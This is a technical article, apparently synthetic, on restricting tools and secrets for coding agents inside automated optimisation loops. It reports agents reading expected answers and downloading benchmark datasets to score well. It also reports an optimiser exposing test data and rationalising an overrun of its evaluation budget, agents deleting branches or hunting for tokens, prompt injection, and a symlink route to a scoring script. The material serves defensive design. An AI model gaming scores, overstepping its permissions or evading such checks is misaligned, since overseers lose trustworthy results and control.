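# Forbidden tools and secret handling for coding agents during optimisation

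## Coding agents and the loops that optimise them

A coding agent is a software system in which a language model writes and changes code using a developer's tools. It can list and edit files, run tests and read error messages. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. Engineers have long improved such agents by hand, reading failed runs and adjusting the instructions, but a program can now do much of this work. It proposes a change to the agent, runs the changed agent on a set of tasks, and keeps the change if the score goes up. This loop can run for many rounds without anyone watching the individual commands, while the agents may have access to a command line, a network connection and any passwords within reach. The people who run the loop therefore have to decide which tools to forbid while it runs, and how to keep passwords and keys out of what the agents read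 and record.

### From request to result

A language model on its own can only turn text into more text, so it needs a harness to do things such as open a file. The harness is the program around the model that builds its prompts, offers it tools and carries out its tool calls. *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, *A = (H, M)*, of harness and model. Definitions of the harness vary slightly. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the code that determines what information the model sees, whereas OpenAI's worked guide for developers, *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, also includes instructions, tools, routing and validation checks. The wider definition is more useful for questions of access because it includes the list of tools.

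*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one tool call through OpenAI's harness. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools with their parameters, a description of the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request. One of the tools, `shell`, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. The command runs only when the harness starts it. The harness captures the output and appends both the request and the output to the prompt under a matching identifier. The model receives the text of the file only when the harness sends it this longer prompt. The cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model returns an ordinary message instead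 of another tool call.

A harness can refuse a tool call after the model requests it and before it runs. The output of a call needs as much care, because it becomes part of the prompts that follow. If a command prints a configuration file with a password in it, the password reaches the model, the company that hosts the model, and the trace, which is the record of one run's prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. A secret is any value that grants access to whoever holds it, such as a password, an API key or a login token.

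Many agents run their commands in a sandbox, an execution environment in which something outside the agent limits the use of files, processes and the network. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from other suppliers, which connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), have to enforce their own guardrails.

### What an optimiser can change

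The agent or algorithm that proposes changes in order to raise the score is the optimiser. Each proposed version of the coding agent, which the loop runs and scores, is a candidate. *Elicitation or Expansion* (2026) puts the goal in one line. For a model *M* in a harness *H*, a task *x* from a collection of tasks, and a trace *τ* that results from running the agent on *x*, a scoring function *r* gives a number, and the quantity to raise is its average:

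$$J(M,H)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X},\ \tau\sim\pi_{M,H}(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(\tau,x)\,]$$

The average covers both the tasks and the random variation between runs of the same agent. An optimiser can raise *J* by rewriting *H*'s prompt or any of its code, or by changing the numerical weights inside *M*.

Rewriting the prompt is the lightest of these interventions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such loops in production, mostly for agents that review contracts and in one case for a model that rates code. One model reads the failing training cases and writes a diagnosis, another drafts a small patch to the prompt, and a third grades the patch against a rubric. An orchestrating agent, the only component with tools, applies the patch and reruns the agent on the training cases. The pass rate is the share of cases in which the output agrees with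 a human reviewer's decision or satisfies a written assertion. The loop keeps the patch if it passes a set of mechanical checks and the grader's review, and the pass rate does not fall.

When the optimiser rewrites the whole harness, it is usually a coding agent itself. Lee and colleagues used Claude Code. In each round, the agent looks through a folder with the source code, scores and traces of all earlier candidates, then writes new harnesses, each a single Python program. The loop runs every valid harness around an unchanged model on a "search set" of tasks and saves the code, score and full logs to the folder. A typical run produces about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. Only the best candidates, judged on accuracy and sometimes on cost, go on to a final test, and the optimiser never sees the test results.

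Withholding traces from the optimiser would simplify security, but it can also make the resulting candidates much less accurate. Lee and colleagues tested this on a text-classification task. An optimiser that saw only code and scores produced candidates with a median accuracy of 34.6 per cent. Adding written summaries of the runs raised the median to 34.9 per cent. With the raw traces, it was 50.0 per cent. This is only one task, and not a coding task, but the gap is wide enough to explain why people who build these loops want the optimiser to read traces even if they contain secrets.

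Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model's weights. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the variant common for code, in which output is judged by a program, such as a unit test, rather than by a model of human taste. The Qwen Team describes its own set-up in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team takes a real fix from GitHub, returns the repository to its state before the fix, and packs it into a container with a script that runs the tests. The model attempts the task inside its harness. The script returns pass or fail, and the training algorithm shifts the weights to make the choices in passing runs more probable. This update produces the next candidate, which is the same model with slightly different weights, and the loop keeps those weights.

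The optimiser in this last case is a mathematical procedure with no tools or prompt, so every restriction must apply to the candidate and the container around it.

### Two roles, two sets of permissions

When the optimiser is an agent, it often works under quite different conditions from the candidate. Ravichandran and colleagues, at Netflix, built an optimiser that improves the tools other agents use. It runs in a sandbox with a folder of old traces and the tools' source code. It may edit the tool files, and a validation step rejects any proposal that adds, deletes or changes anything else. It never runs the agents that use the tools. Those agents call the actual tools, and for part of the study the traces came from logs of Netflix's production traffic. Such an optimiser could come across a secret without network access if a tool had once printed one into a log.

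Other designs distribute permissions differently. The models that diagnose and draft in Wahi's loop have no tools and receive their training cases as text. *HERO* (2026), which reuses the Meta-Harness loop for program-writing tasks, lets candidates call read-only diagnostic tools but keeps evaluation examples and reference labels inaccessible during optimisation. The optimiser can also be much better equipped than the candidate. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) gave the optimiser file, version-control and web tools, while the candidate for one question-answering task started with only Wikipedia.

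Restricting either the optimiser or the candidate does not restrict the other. An optimiser without network access can still write a harness that opens a connection when the loop runs it as a candidate. Wahi's records include a similar case, in which the drafting model had no tools but mechanical checks rejected three of its patches because they contained instructions for the target agent to read files or run commands. Likewise, a candidate with no access to the reference answers still benefits from them if the optimiser has read them and copied them into the candidate's prompt.

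### Why an agent does something forbidden

Often the cause is an honest mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log, in which agents deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database. In another case, an agent hit a login error halfway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens without asking. Anthropic distinguishes misunderstanding from overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. This distinction matters little when writing access rules, because in both cases the agent causes damage while trying to do its job.

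Unlike accidental damage, prompt injection involves an adversary, who plants instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output. The agent then follows them as if they came from its user. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, treats the two as separate problems and worries more about injection. During optimisation, planted text can reach the optimiser too. When a candidate fetches a page, the page goes into the trace, which the optimiser later reads to find out why the run failed.

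The remaining source is the pursuit of a higher score. Anthropic's threat model doesn't list it separately; its last item is a misaligned model with its own goal. The omission is understandable because the threat model is meant for agents working for a user, and ordinary sessions aren't scored. In an optimisation loop, however, the agent's task is to raise the score. *SpecBench* (2026) offers a usable test for reward hacking, which is whether a change improves the public metric that the loop can see without improving a private metric of the real task.

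An optimisation loop can promote a harmful change without any bad intent. Wahi describes an early prototype in which one model rated codebases from 1 to 5 and an optimiser rewrote that model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One proposed patch replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the rating model returned prose that contained no ratings, and the harness silently filled in a 3 for every missing rating. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the original ratings had been, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the prompt with no rubric, a mistake that only a human audit caught.

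Tools give agents easier ways to score well than doing the task. In some of Wahi's early runs, the agents could read files, and their workspace still contained the results of earlier evaluations, including expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47 on a contract suite, while the same agent scored 68.1 per cent in a clean workspace without tools. The difference is only a rough measure of the cheating, because this is a single engineer's field report on small suites and removing tools may also reduce an agent's legitimate performance. The agents also gave the expected answer in a case where that answer was an authoring error. No sensible analysis would have produced it, so this match is stronger evidence of cheating, and it is what exposed the runs.

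Optimisation strengthens this third cause much more than the other two, because the loop keeps versions of the agent that score higher. Deleting the wrong branch does not normally raise a score, and neither, in general, does following an injected instruction, which serves an outsider. The loop is built to find actions that do raise the score. Suppose one candidate in a hundred uses a forbidden shortcut. A person who tries a single version will probably never see it. A loop that tries 60 versions has about a 45 per cent chance of finding it (1 − 0.99⁶⁰, if their chances are independent). The loop then ranks that version at or near the top, and later candidates inherit the shortcut, since the optimiser in Meta-Harness often started from a strong earlier harness. In reinforcement learning the effect is more direct, because each rewarded shortcut makes the same shortcut more probable in the next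 run.

Coding agents also get less supervision in an optimisation loop than in ordinary use. By default, Claude Code asks its user before it runs a command. Users approve 93 per cent of these requests, by Anthropic's count, but they can refuse. An optimisation loop that waited for approval of every command would hardly finish. OpenAI's guide recommends that a developer approve each change to the harness at first, but it also describes loops that merge and deploy the changes automatically.

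*The Verification Horizon* calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. That seems too strong for any particular loop at a particular time. In the paper's own results, the share of benchmark tasks that the model resolved by hacking fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent with a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor on the agent's behaviour. Some gains also look like real improvement. On Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and by 10.5 on cases the optimiser had never seen, though there were only 19 unseen cases. The claim is still about right as a default assumption when deciding what an unattended agent may touch, because the loop should be expected to find any forbidden action that is rewarded.

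In the software tasks that the Qwen Team trains on, the tests check only the final state of the code. A candidate that fetches the published fix from the internet (answer retrieval) gets the same reward as one that works the fix out, and reading a password along the way doesn't lower the reward. Whoever runs the loop therefore has to discourage both by other means. That requires deciding which tools to deny the optimiser, which to deny the candidate, and how to enforce the bans on a model under pressure to score well. Since both roles need to read files and traces to be useful, a further question is how much protection is added by removing secrets from what they read.

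## Which tool classes to forbid, and why

It makes more sense to write rules for tool classes, groups of tools that share an effect, than for tool names. Names vary, since one harness calls its command tool `bash` and another `shell_exec`, and some harnesses load more tools after a run has begun. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) inventoried one coding agent's tools from inside a session and could see only 30 per cent of them at the start. Every effect was already available, though, because one of the visible tools was a shell, which runs any command it receives.

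The most important tool classes to forbid during optimisation are those that run commands, reach the network, write files or delete them. Each can harm the machine that runs the loop, other people's systems, or the validity of the score. An invalid score is the easiest of these to overlook, because the loop keeps running and reporting progress.

### What each class permits

A shell command can do anything that the user's account can do. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, a manual page for the command-line agent Copilot CLI, gives the examples of installing packages, deleting files, pushing code and making network requests. An unrestricted shell can therefore do everything the other three classes can, and banning any of them separately has little effect while the agent still has the shell. A careless command on the host can delete a folder that other jobs depend on. Pushed code goes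 into a repository that colleagues share. The score becomes meaningless if the agent uses the shell to read the expected answers or change the scoring script.

Coding agents need a shell mainly to run tests, and a test runner can do that instead. When the agent calls the runner, the harness runs one fixed command and returns the results. A list of permitted commands is more flexible. For example, Copilot CLI can allow every Git command except `git push`, which sends changes to a shared server.

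According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, the two main dangers of open network access are that an outsider can gain remote control of the machine and that private code or secrets can leave it. The agent's traffic can also disrupt other people's servers. Network access can make the score misleading too, because the agent can look up the fixes and answers to many benchmarks online.

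Many coding tasks need the network only to install packages. A package mirror, a local copy of a package repository, supplies them without opening the rest of the internet. The operator should freeze the mirror at the date of the task, because a later release of the library may already contain the fix the candidate has to find. If a task needs particular sites, NVIDIA recommends a tight allowlist that a proxy enforces. It also recommends limiting which servers can translate site names into addresses, because those lookups can carry data out too.

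Optimisers and coding agents need to write files, so the rule has to restrict where they write. NVIDIA is concerned about files outside the workspace, the folder assigned to the agent. These include start-up scripts that the system runs automatically, so anything the agent writes in them will later run as commands, possibly outside the sandbox. In an optimisation loop, some of the most damaging writes may be inside the workspace, if it holds the tests, the scoring script or the record of earlier scores. The narrower tool is an editor that can write to only one directory, with everything that determines the score kept elsewhere.

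The Netflix optimiser enforces such a limit after the edit, with a validation step that rejects changes to anything but the tool files. *OptiMAS* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also restricts what kind of content its optimiser can write. The optimiser improves systems of one or more agents. It can rewrite their prompts and written skills, divide the work differently and change which agent has which tools, but it chooses those tools from a fixed library and does not write new ones.

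An agent can erase a file's contents by overwriting them, so banning delete tools does little unless overwriting is also limited. Deletion still needs its own rule because it may be irreversible. In a loop that counts passing tests, deleting a failing test can raise the score, and deleting a trace removes the evidence of how a candidate got its score.

Reversible removal keeps most of the benefit. The OptiMAS optimiser writes itself a plan at each step and may not erase any item in it. It must mark an item that no longer applies as "dropped" and give a reason, so the whole plan can still be inspected. Version control similarly keeps deleted files recoverable if the agent cannot rewrite the history. A candidate can delete freely when it works on a copy of the repository that the loop discards after each run.

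### The closure of a tool set

Since the effects of tools combine, a list of bans can look complete and still permit what it forbids. The closure of a tool set is every effect that its tools can produce together. Let *T* be the set of tools and eff(*t*) the effects of one tool *t* on its own. Start with all the direct effects, then keep adding whatever becomes possible once earlier effects have changed the files and other inputs that the tools work on:

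$$S_0=\bigcup_{t\in T}\mathrm{eff}(t)$$

$$S_{n+1}=S_n\cup\{e:\ \text{some } t\in T \text{ can produce } e \text{ after effects in } S_n\}$$

The closure cl(*T*) is the union of all these sets. A ban on an effect *e* holds only if *e* lies outside cl(*T*).

An agent that has no shell, only the tools "edit file" and "run tests", can still execute commands after one edit. Its direct effects, *S*₀, are changing files in the repository and running the tests. Because the tests execute the project's code, which the agent can edit, *S*₁ contains the running of arbitrary code. *S*₂ then contains everything that a program started by the test runner may do, which could include reading or deleting files elsewhere on the machine and opening network connections.

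Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, acknowledge this limit in their permission system, CapScope. CapScope sorts tools by effect (reading, writing or execution) and checks each call against a permission for that effect. An execution permission might cover only pytest, a common program for running Python tests. But pytest imports the project's modules, and checking the call doesn't reveal what those modules will do. Bouras and colleagues therefore still want a sandbox around the process.

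Adding a tool never shrinks the closure, and may enlarge it by more than the tool's own effects. An agent that can only read files may expose a password to the model and the trace, but it cannot send the password to a stranger, and an agent that can only use the network has no private file to send. An agent with both tools can read the file and send it. Judging each tool safe on its own therefore doesn't establish that the set is safe.

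Removing a tool may leave the set of effects an agent can produce unchanged. Takashita sorted his agent's abilities into ten effects and checked which would remain if he removed every tool named for that effect. Five would, because the shell could still produce them. This is one author's count from a single agent's session, so the number would differ for another agent, but the mechanism applies wherever a shell remains.

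Takashita also compared two ways of checking a ban in a trading application, after planting eight forbidden paths in its code. The existing test, a denylist of forbidden strings, caught two. A check that followed the program's calls to see what each part could reach caught all eight. Its perfect score is less impressive because Takashita built the check and planted the paths himself. The denylist's poor result is more telling because the application was already using that test.

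An operator can shrink the closure without removing either tool from the example. If the tests run in a container with no network connection, no edit to the code can produce network access, provided the container's isolation works. The operating system enforces such limits on every program that the test runner starts. A harness that only inspects tool calls can't do this because, as NVIDIA points out, it can inspect a call before it runs but loses control once another process takes over.

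### Closures that cross from one agent to another

The optimisation loop is structured like the two-tool agent, because a harness optimiser edits code and the loop then runs that code with the candidate's permissions. The optimiser's closure therefore has to include what the loop does with the edited code.

Delegation has a similar effect. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose main agent has only two tools, one to delegate a subtask and one to finish. It cannot access files or websites itself. But it creates another agent for each subtask and chooses that agent's tools, so its closure covers every tool it can assign. A reviewer who read only the main agent's own tool list would seriously underestimate what it can do.

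Dividing tools between agents helps against prompt injection. Before the agent reads any file, CapScope uses a separate model call to predict which files and commands the task will need, based only on the user's request and the names of the project's files. The harness uses this prediction as a fixed limit on access and gives each sub-agent only part of it, so the agent that runs the tests cannot edit the source code. Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five Python repair tasks, with instructions planted in five kinds of places and three runs of each combination. The planted action took effect in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the three broader permission schemes they tested.

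That is strong evidence for the division when an outsider's text reaches one agent at a time. It is weaker evidence for the division when agents pursue a higher score, which Bouras and colleagues did not test. In that case the reward goes to the whole group, which can still edit and run code, so the closure that matters is that of all the agents' tools together.

### What the four classes leave out

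Reading is the most important tool class that permission systems tend to leave unrestricted. Most treat it as harmless because it changes nothing on the machine, and Copilot CLI allows it without asking. In an optimisation loop, reading alone can invalidate the score if the agent has access to the expected answers, as it did in some of Wahi's early runs. Reading a secret also copies it into the trace.

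The use of credentials is missing too. Network access lets an agent send requests, but credentials determine what those requests can do. An agent with a write-access token can push code to a repository or delete cloud storage without touching a local file. A credential proxy can keep the token from the agent, but any request the proxy approves remains in the closure.

A third gap is files that look like data but later run as instructions. Coding agents load settings that can contain hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically, for example when the user submits a prompt. Other settings start MCP servers or list the commands the agent is permitted to run. If these files are stored in the workspace, a rule that allows writing anywhere in it also lets the agent change them. NVIDIA therefore treats them separately, and notes that hooks and MCP start-up commands often run outside the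 sandbox.

The Red Team's full list has three controls that it considers mandatory and six that it recommends:

| Control | Status | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known destinations | Mandatory | Theft of data, remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Lasting footholds, sandbox escape, code execution |
| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | Misuse of hooks, skills and local MCP settings |
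| Prevent reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Exploration of the host, disclosure |
| Sandbox the whole development environment and everything it starts | Recommended | Hooks and start-up scripts that run without limits |
| Give the sandbox its own operating-system kernel through virtualisation | Recommended | Attacks on the host's kernel |
| Ask the user every time an action would break isolation | Recommended | One approval that covers many later actions |
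| Inject secrets when needed, without sharing them with the agent | Recommended | Disclosure of secrets |
| Manage the sandbox's lifetime | Recommended | Build-up of code, intellectual property and secrets |

NVIDIA drew up the list for developers who work alongside an agent, with prompt injection as the main threat. An optimisation loop changes some of the priorities. Limits on reading should be mandatory, because a candidate that can find the answers will tend to win. Clean-up between runs should also be mandatory, because one candidate's leftovers can contain the next candidate's answers. NVIDIA's suggested scheme lets the agent work freely in the workspace, except on configuration files, and permits a few named operations outside it. Everything else is referred to the user unless a company-wide denylist forbids it. In an unattended loop, nobody is there to approve those requests, so they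 have to be refused.

### Bans by role

A prompt optimiser needs far less access than a candidate that repairs software. Ruan and colleagues used a model to improve their lead agent's instructions. The model received the traces, results and costs of earlier runs and proposed edits to the prompt. Such a model can work without tools, like the models that draft patches in Wahi's loop. The following defaults apply the closure argument to the four roles in these loops.

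| Role | Shell | Network | Write | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimiser | Forbid; a fixed program reruns the agent | Forbid | Only the prompt, as a proposed patch | Forbid; keep every earlier version |
| Harness optimiser | Forbid, or replace with a test runner in a sandbox that has no secrets | Forbid | Only the candidate's source folder; never the scoring code, stored scores, traces or permission settings | Forbid outside that folder; use version control inside it |
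| Candidate under test | Allow in a disposable container if the task needs it | Forbid for coding tasks; offer a package mirror | Its own copy of the repository; never the copy of the tests used for scoring | Allow in the disposable copy |
| Model in reinforcement learning | As for the candidate, with a new container for each run | Forbid by default, from the first run | As for the candidate, with the scoring script out of reach | Allow in the container; store the trace elsewhere |

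The two bottom rows differ little in the tools they allow, but a mistake does more harm in reinforcement learning. A flawed rule in an ordinary test produces a wrong score, which the operator can discard, whereas in training the reward for a forbidden action has already changed the model's weights by the time anyone notices it. The last item in the harness optimiser's "write" column is especially important because the OptiMAS optimiser may change its candidates' tool permissions, so a ban on a candidate's tool is secure only if the optimiser cannot restore the tool.

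Cheng and colleagues limited their optimiser's own access. It can read, write, edit and search files, and ask other models about long documents and images. Its tool list contains no shell, web access or delete tool. It reads the full traces of the training runs, but for a separate set of validation tasks it receives only the accuracy, which stops it from fitting its changes to those tasks.

The candidates' restrictions depended on the benchmark. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues, candidates had a shell inside a container but no web search. On BrowseComp and GAIA-text, two sets of difficult questions, they had search, page retrieval and downloads but no shell or programming tools. Search and programming were each acceptable alone, but the restrictions were needed because agents with both in early trials found the published datasets behind the questions, downloaded them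 and extracted the answers with short programs.

These bans are sensible, but each depends on something outside the tool list. Removing web search keeps the software candidates offline only if their container has no internet connection. The ban on code in the question benchmarks works because the remaining file tools cannot open the compressed format that such datasets often use. It would offer little protection if the answers were available as plain text. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often the agents found the answers or how much this raised their scores, so we don't know how large a problem the bans solved.

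The answers were even more accessible in *MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which tests whether agents can judge if a proposed change to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, was ready for the maintainers to accept. The maintainers' decisions are on public web pages, and a repository's history can also reveal them. The agents under test, Codex and Claude Code, therefore could not edit files, install software or use the network. They also could not consult the version history, although doing so only involves reading.

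Codex's allowlist had 22 command-line programs, mostly for listing, searching and displaying text. It left out Git, Python and the usual download programs. Codex also ran in a read-only sandbox, which was necessary because a few of the 22 programs can write files or start other programs. Claude Code's allowlist had a file reader, a tool for finding files by name and 18 shell commands. Both agents were instructed not to run builds or tests. In the later stages of the evaluation, Xie and colleagues instead supplied the results of automated checks as text, so the agents had the information without being able to execute code.

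Codex reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and unaccepted changes) of 52.0 per cent when it had the most information. An agent that could look up the decisions should have done far better, so the low score is consistent with the bans having worked. It doesn't show that either agent would have cheated without them, because Xie and colleagues do not report a run with the restrictions lifted.

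### What a ban costs

One objection to broad bans is that they remove abilities the loop is trying to improve. A software agent that cannot run tests has to guess whether its fix works. Cheng and colleagues gave their software candidates a shell because a poor starting score might otherwise reflect only a missing tool. Bans can also weaken the optimiser, and an experiment with one called SPEAR measured the loss from removing code execution. An over-restricted loop may also optimise an agent to work well without tools it will have in actual use.

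The usual objection to forbidding a tool is that it should be narrowed first, and the available results suggest that this can be done with little loss in completed work. With CapScope's narrow permissions, agents completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 68 to 72 under the broader schemes. However, five small tasks are too few to rule out a larger loss elsewhere.

Permissions can also be limited in time. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested PORTICO, a monitor that grants access to one resource for one effect and withdraws it when the subtask ends. With PORTICO, agents finished work that a fixed, narrow set of permissions had blocked, and no forbidden action took place. In a separate comparison, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its subtask had ended, while a system without withdrawal allowed all ten. Both systems completed the tasks equally well.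 These were small, controlled tests, and PORTICO's guarantees hold only if every tool goes through the monitor and someone has described each tool's effects correctly.

When Santos-Grueiro let agents request access more broadly, the number of blocked proposals rose from 67 to 84, though the agents still took no forbidden action. Every refused call uses time and part of the agent's budget, so if a tool will stay off-limits for the whole run, it is better to hide it from the model. GitHub recommends this for benchmarking sessions, with web search as its example.

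Narrowing a tool also takes more work than removing it. Someone has to build the narrow version and then work out everything it lets the agent do, which can be far more than a name like "run tests" suggests. If a role doesn't need a class of tools, removing the class is simpler and easier to check. If the role does need it, as a software candidate needs to execute code, the operator should assume that the agent can run any program and should put the limits on the agent's container.

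## Rules in the prompt and rules in the harness

The easiest way to forbid an action is to write the ban into the agent's prompt. To test how well this works on an optimiser, Ursekar and colleagues switched off every technical limit in VeRO, their system for optimising agents, and left only written instructions. The optimiser was Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 with unrestricted shell access. It had to improve an agent that answers GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with 98 for training and 100 for the final test. Its instructions were not to look at the test questions or answers, not to edit the scoring code, and to run at most eight evaluations on the training questions.

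After the run, a second model, GPT-5.4, compared each of the optimiser's 258 messages with a list of permitted and forbidden actions. It flagged ten violations. Four were for exposing test data, because the optimiser had printed test questions with their correct answers. The other six were for exceeding the evaluation budget.

The ten flags cover at most four separate incidents, because two of the test-data flags refer to one command and its output, and all six budget flags refer to the same excess. The optimiser ran ten training evaluations in two rounds, counted nine because one version had appeared in both, and reasoned that nine would fit a budget of eight if the repeated version counted as "shared". Five later messages restated the total. Ursekar and colleagues print excerpts from the trace for both kinds of violation, so the breaches are real, but they don't report checking the judge's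 verdicts by hand, and the judge may have missed other breaches.

The instructions were partly at fault. They allowed eight evaluations on a validation set, but this task had no validation set. They also permitted evaluation only on the training and validation sets, but the workflow in the same prompt began and ended with a test-set evaluation. The optimiser counted its test evaluations against a budget of eight, apparently the one meant for validation. It then planned to run a second version on the test set to see if it did better than the first. Choosing between versions by their test scores can spoil the final result just as much as reading a few test questions. The judge was instructed to accept any evaluation that revealed only an overall score, so this did not count as a violation.

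The experiment shows that a capable model can break a clear rule when no attacker is involved. One run on one task cannot show how often optimisers break written rules, though, and Ursekar and colleagues do not report a matching run with VeRO's limits in place. The first test question appeared when the optimiser checked the dataset's structure while waiting for another job to finish, which looks more like carelessness than cheating. The judge found no edits to the scoring code and no hard-coded answers, so the optimiser kept some of its rules, but an operator who relies on the prompt cannot know in advance which rules an agent will keep.

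### Limits on the optimiser's search

VeRO's normal set-up turns the same rules into limits on what the optimiser can reach. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all programs that could serve as the candidate and $\mathcal{E}$ the scoring function. Ursekar and colleagues define the optimiser's task as

$$A^*=\underset{A\in\mathcal{A}_r}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}^{\text{test}}}\big[\mathcal{E}(A(x))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad n_{\mathcal{E}}\le B$$

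The set $\mathcal{A}_r$ contains only the programs in $\mathcal{A}$ that satisfy the restrictions *r* on which models a candidate may use, which APIs it may call and which files it may access. The number of evaluations so far is $n_{\mathcal{E}}$, and *B* is the budget. An optimiser that is told in the prompt to stay inside $\mathcal{A}_r$ can still reach all of $\mathcal{A}$, whereas VeRO is designed to make the programs outside $\mathcal{A}_r$ unreachable.

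VeRO checks each file operation against patterns of permitted paths, which keeps the optimiser from changing the tests and the scoring code. A separate viewer shows the optimiser examples from the permitted parts of the dataset and withholds the test questions. The shell in VeRO's own optimiser accepts only a few commands for listing and finding files. When Claude Code is the optimiser, VeRO can attach hooks to its tools that record every file change as a new version.

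A gated evaluator enforces the budget. The optimiser submits a request that names a version of the candidate and the examples to run. The evaluator retrieves that version, runs it, stores the results and reduces the remaining budget. Once the budget is used up, it refuses further requests. In the unrestricted experiment, the optimiser could argue that its ninth evaluation was really its eighth, but that argument would have had no effect if the evaluator had kept the count.

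The gate counts only the evaluations that pass through it. An optimiser with a full shell, a copy of the candidate and the training data could run its own evaluations, so the counter's reliability depends on the limits on the other tools. The file rules protect only one copy of the test questions. VeRO's default optimiser has web search, and Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that an optimiser could find answers in public copies of a benchmark and write them into the candidate.

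### How a harness decides on a tool call

Most operators use the permission rules of an ordinary coding agent rather than a purpose-built system like VeRO. The harness applies these rules at two points.

The harness can leave a tool off the list it sends to the model. In Claude Code, a deny rule containing only a tool's name does this, according to Anthropic. Copilot CLI has separate options for listing available and excluded tools. GitHub says that if an operator sets both, the program follows the allowlist and ignores the denylist. A tool that is off the list stays unavailable even if another rule allows it.

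For the tools that remain, the harness checks each call when the model makes it. A matching rule can allow the call, deny it or ask a person. Several rules may match the same call, so their order matters. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A more specific rule does not take priority. If one rule denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service and another allows the command that lists stored files, the listing command stays blocked. Copilot CLI and Codex also put the strictest rule first.

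Deny rules take precedence over allow rules, so a colleague who adds an allow rule cannot accidentally permit something that is denied. The drawback is that an allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad ban. For files, Claude Code lets an operator write exceptions into the deny list. To permit only one cloud command, however, the operator has to allow that command and leave the others unlisted, so how the harness treats unlisted calls matters as much as any rule.

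A path can be a symbolic link, an entry in a folder that points to a file somewhere else, so Claude Code compares its file rules with both the path in the call and the file it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. If the harness cannot work out where a path leads, its file tools refuse the operation. Because the link could change after the check, a tool also confirms when it opens the file that the path still leads to the approved location.

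Compound commands, which join several commands in one line, follow the same logic. Every part needs permission, but one forbidden part is enough to block the line. The whole procedure fits in a short function:

```
decide(call):
    if the tool is not on the tool list:      REFUSE
    targets = every command and path in the call,
              plus the file to which each path leads
    if a deny rule matches any target:        REFUSE
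    if an ask rule matches any target:        ASK
    if allow rules match every target:        RUN
    otherwise:                                ASK
```

Suppose a harness optimiser has tools for reading and editing files. Its rules allow edits in the folder `candidate/` and deny them in `scoring/`. It calls the editing tool on `candidate/agent.py`, an ordinary file. The tool is on the list, and the only target is that path, which matches the allow rule and no deny or ask rule, so the function returns RUN.

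The optimiser then calls the same tool on `candidate/helper.py`, which is a link to `scoring/score.py`. This call has two targets, the link and the script. The deny rule matches the script, so the function returns REFUSE before it checks the allow rule. A harness that compared only the path in the call would have allowed this call too, and the optimiser could have changed its own scoring script.

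The function limits where the optimiser may write, but not what it writes there. If the source code in `candidate/` includes the candidate's own permission check, the optimiser can rewrite that check.

### What the rules of three coding agents cover

Claude Code, Copilot CLI and Codex have similar rule systems, but the same word can have different effects in each. The table compares Claude Code's current rules with those of the other two as of May 2026. OpenAI's *Rules*, the manual page for Codex, describes the Codex rule system as experimental.

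| | Claude Code | Copilot CLI | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of precedence | Deny, ask, allow | Deny before allow | Forbidden, prompt, allow |
| Effect of "allow" | The call runs without asking | The call runs without asking | The command runs outside the sandbox without asking |
| How command rules match | Text of the command, with wildcards | Command and subcommand patterns | First items in the list of arguments |
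| Rules for files | By path, for reading and for editing | For reading and for writing, with optional paths | None in this system |
| Rules for web access | By site, for the page-fetching tool | By web address or site | None in this system |

Codex's "allow" is the most consequential of the three decisions because it lets the matching command run outside the sandbox. It is also the default, so if an operator writes a rule for a dangerous command and forgets to state a decision, the rule permits that command.

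A rule on a file-reading tool might not cover shell commands. In Claude Code, a rule that denies reading a file applies to the built-in file tools and to shell commands that the harness recognises, such as `cat`, when they name the file. It does not apply to a Python script that opens the file itself, or to a search of a whole folder that includes it. Similarly, restricting the page-fetching tool to one site does not stop a shell command from contacting another.

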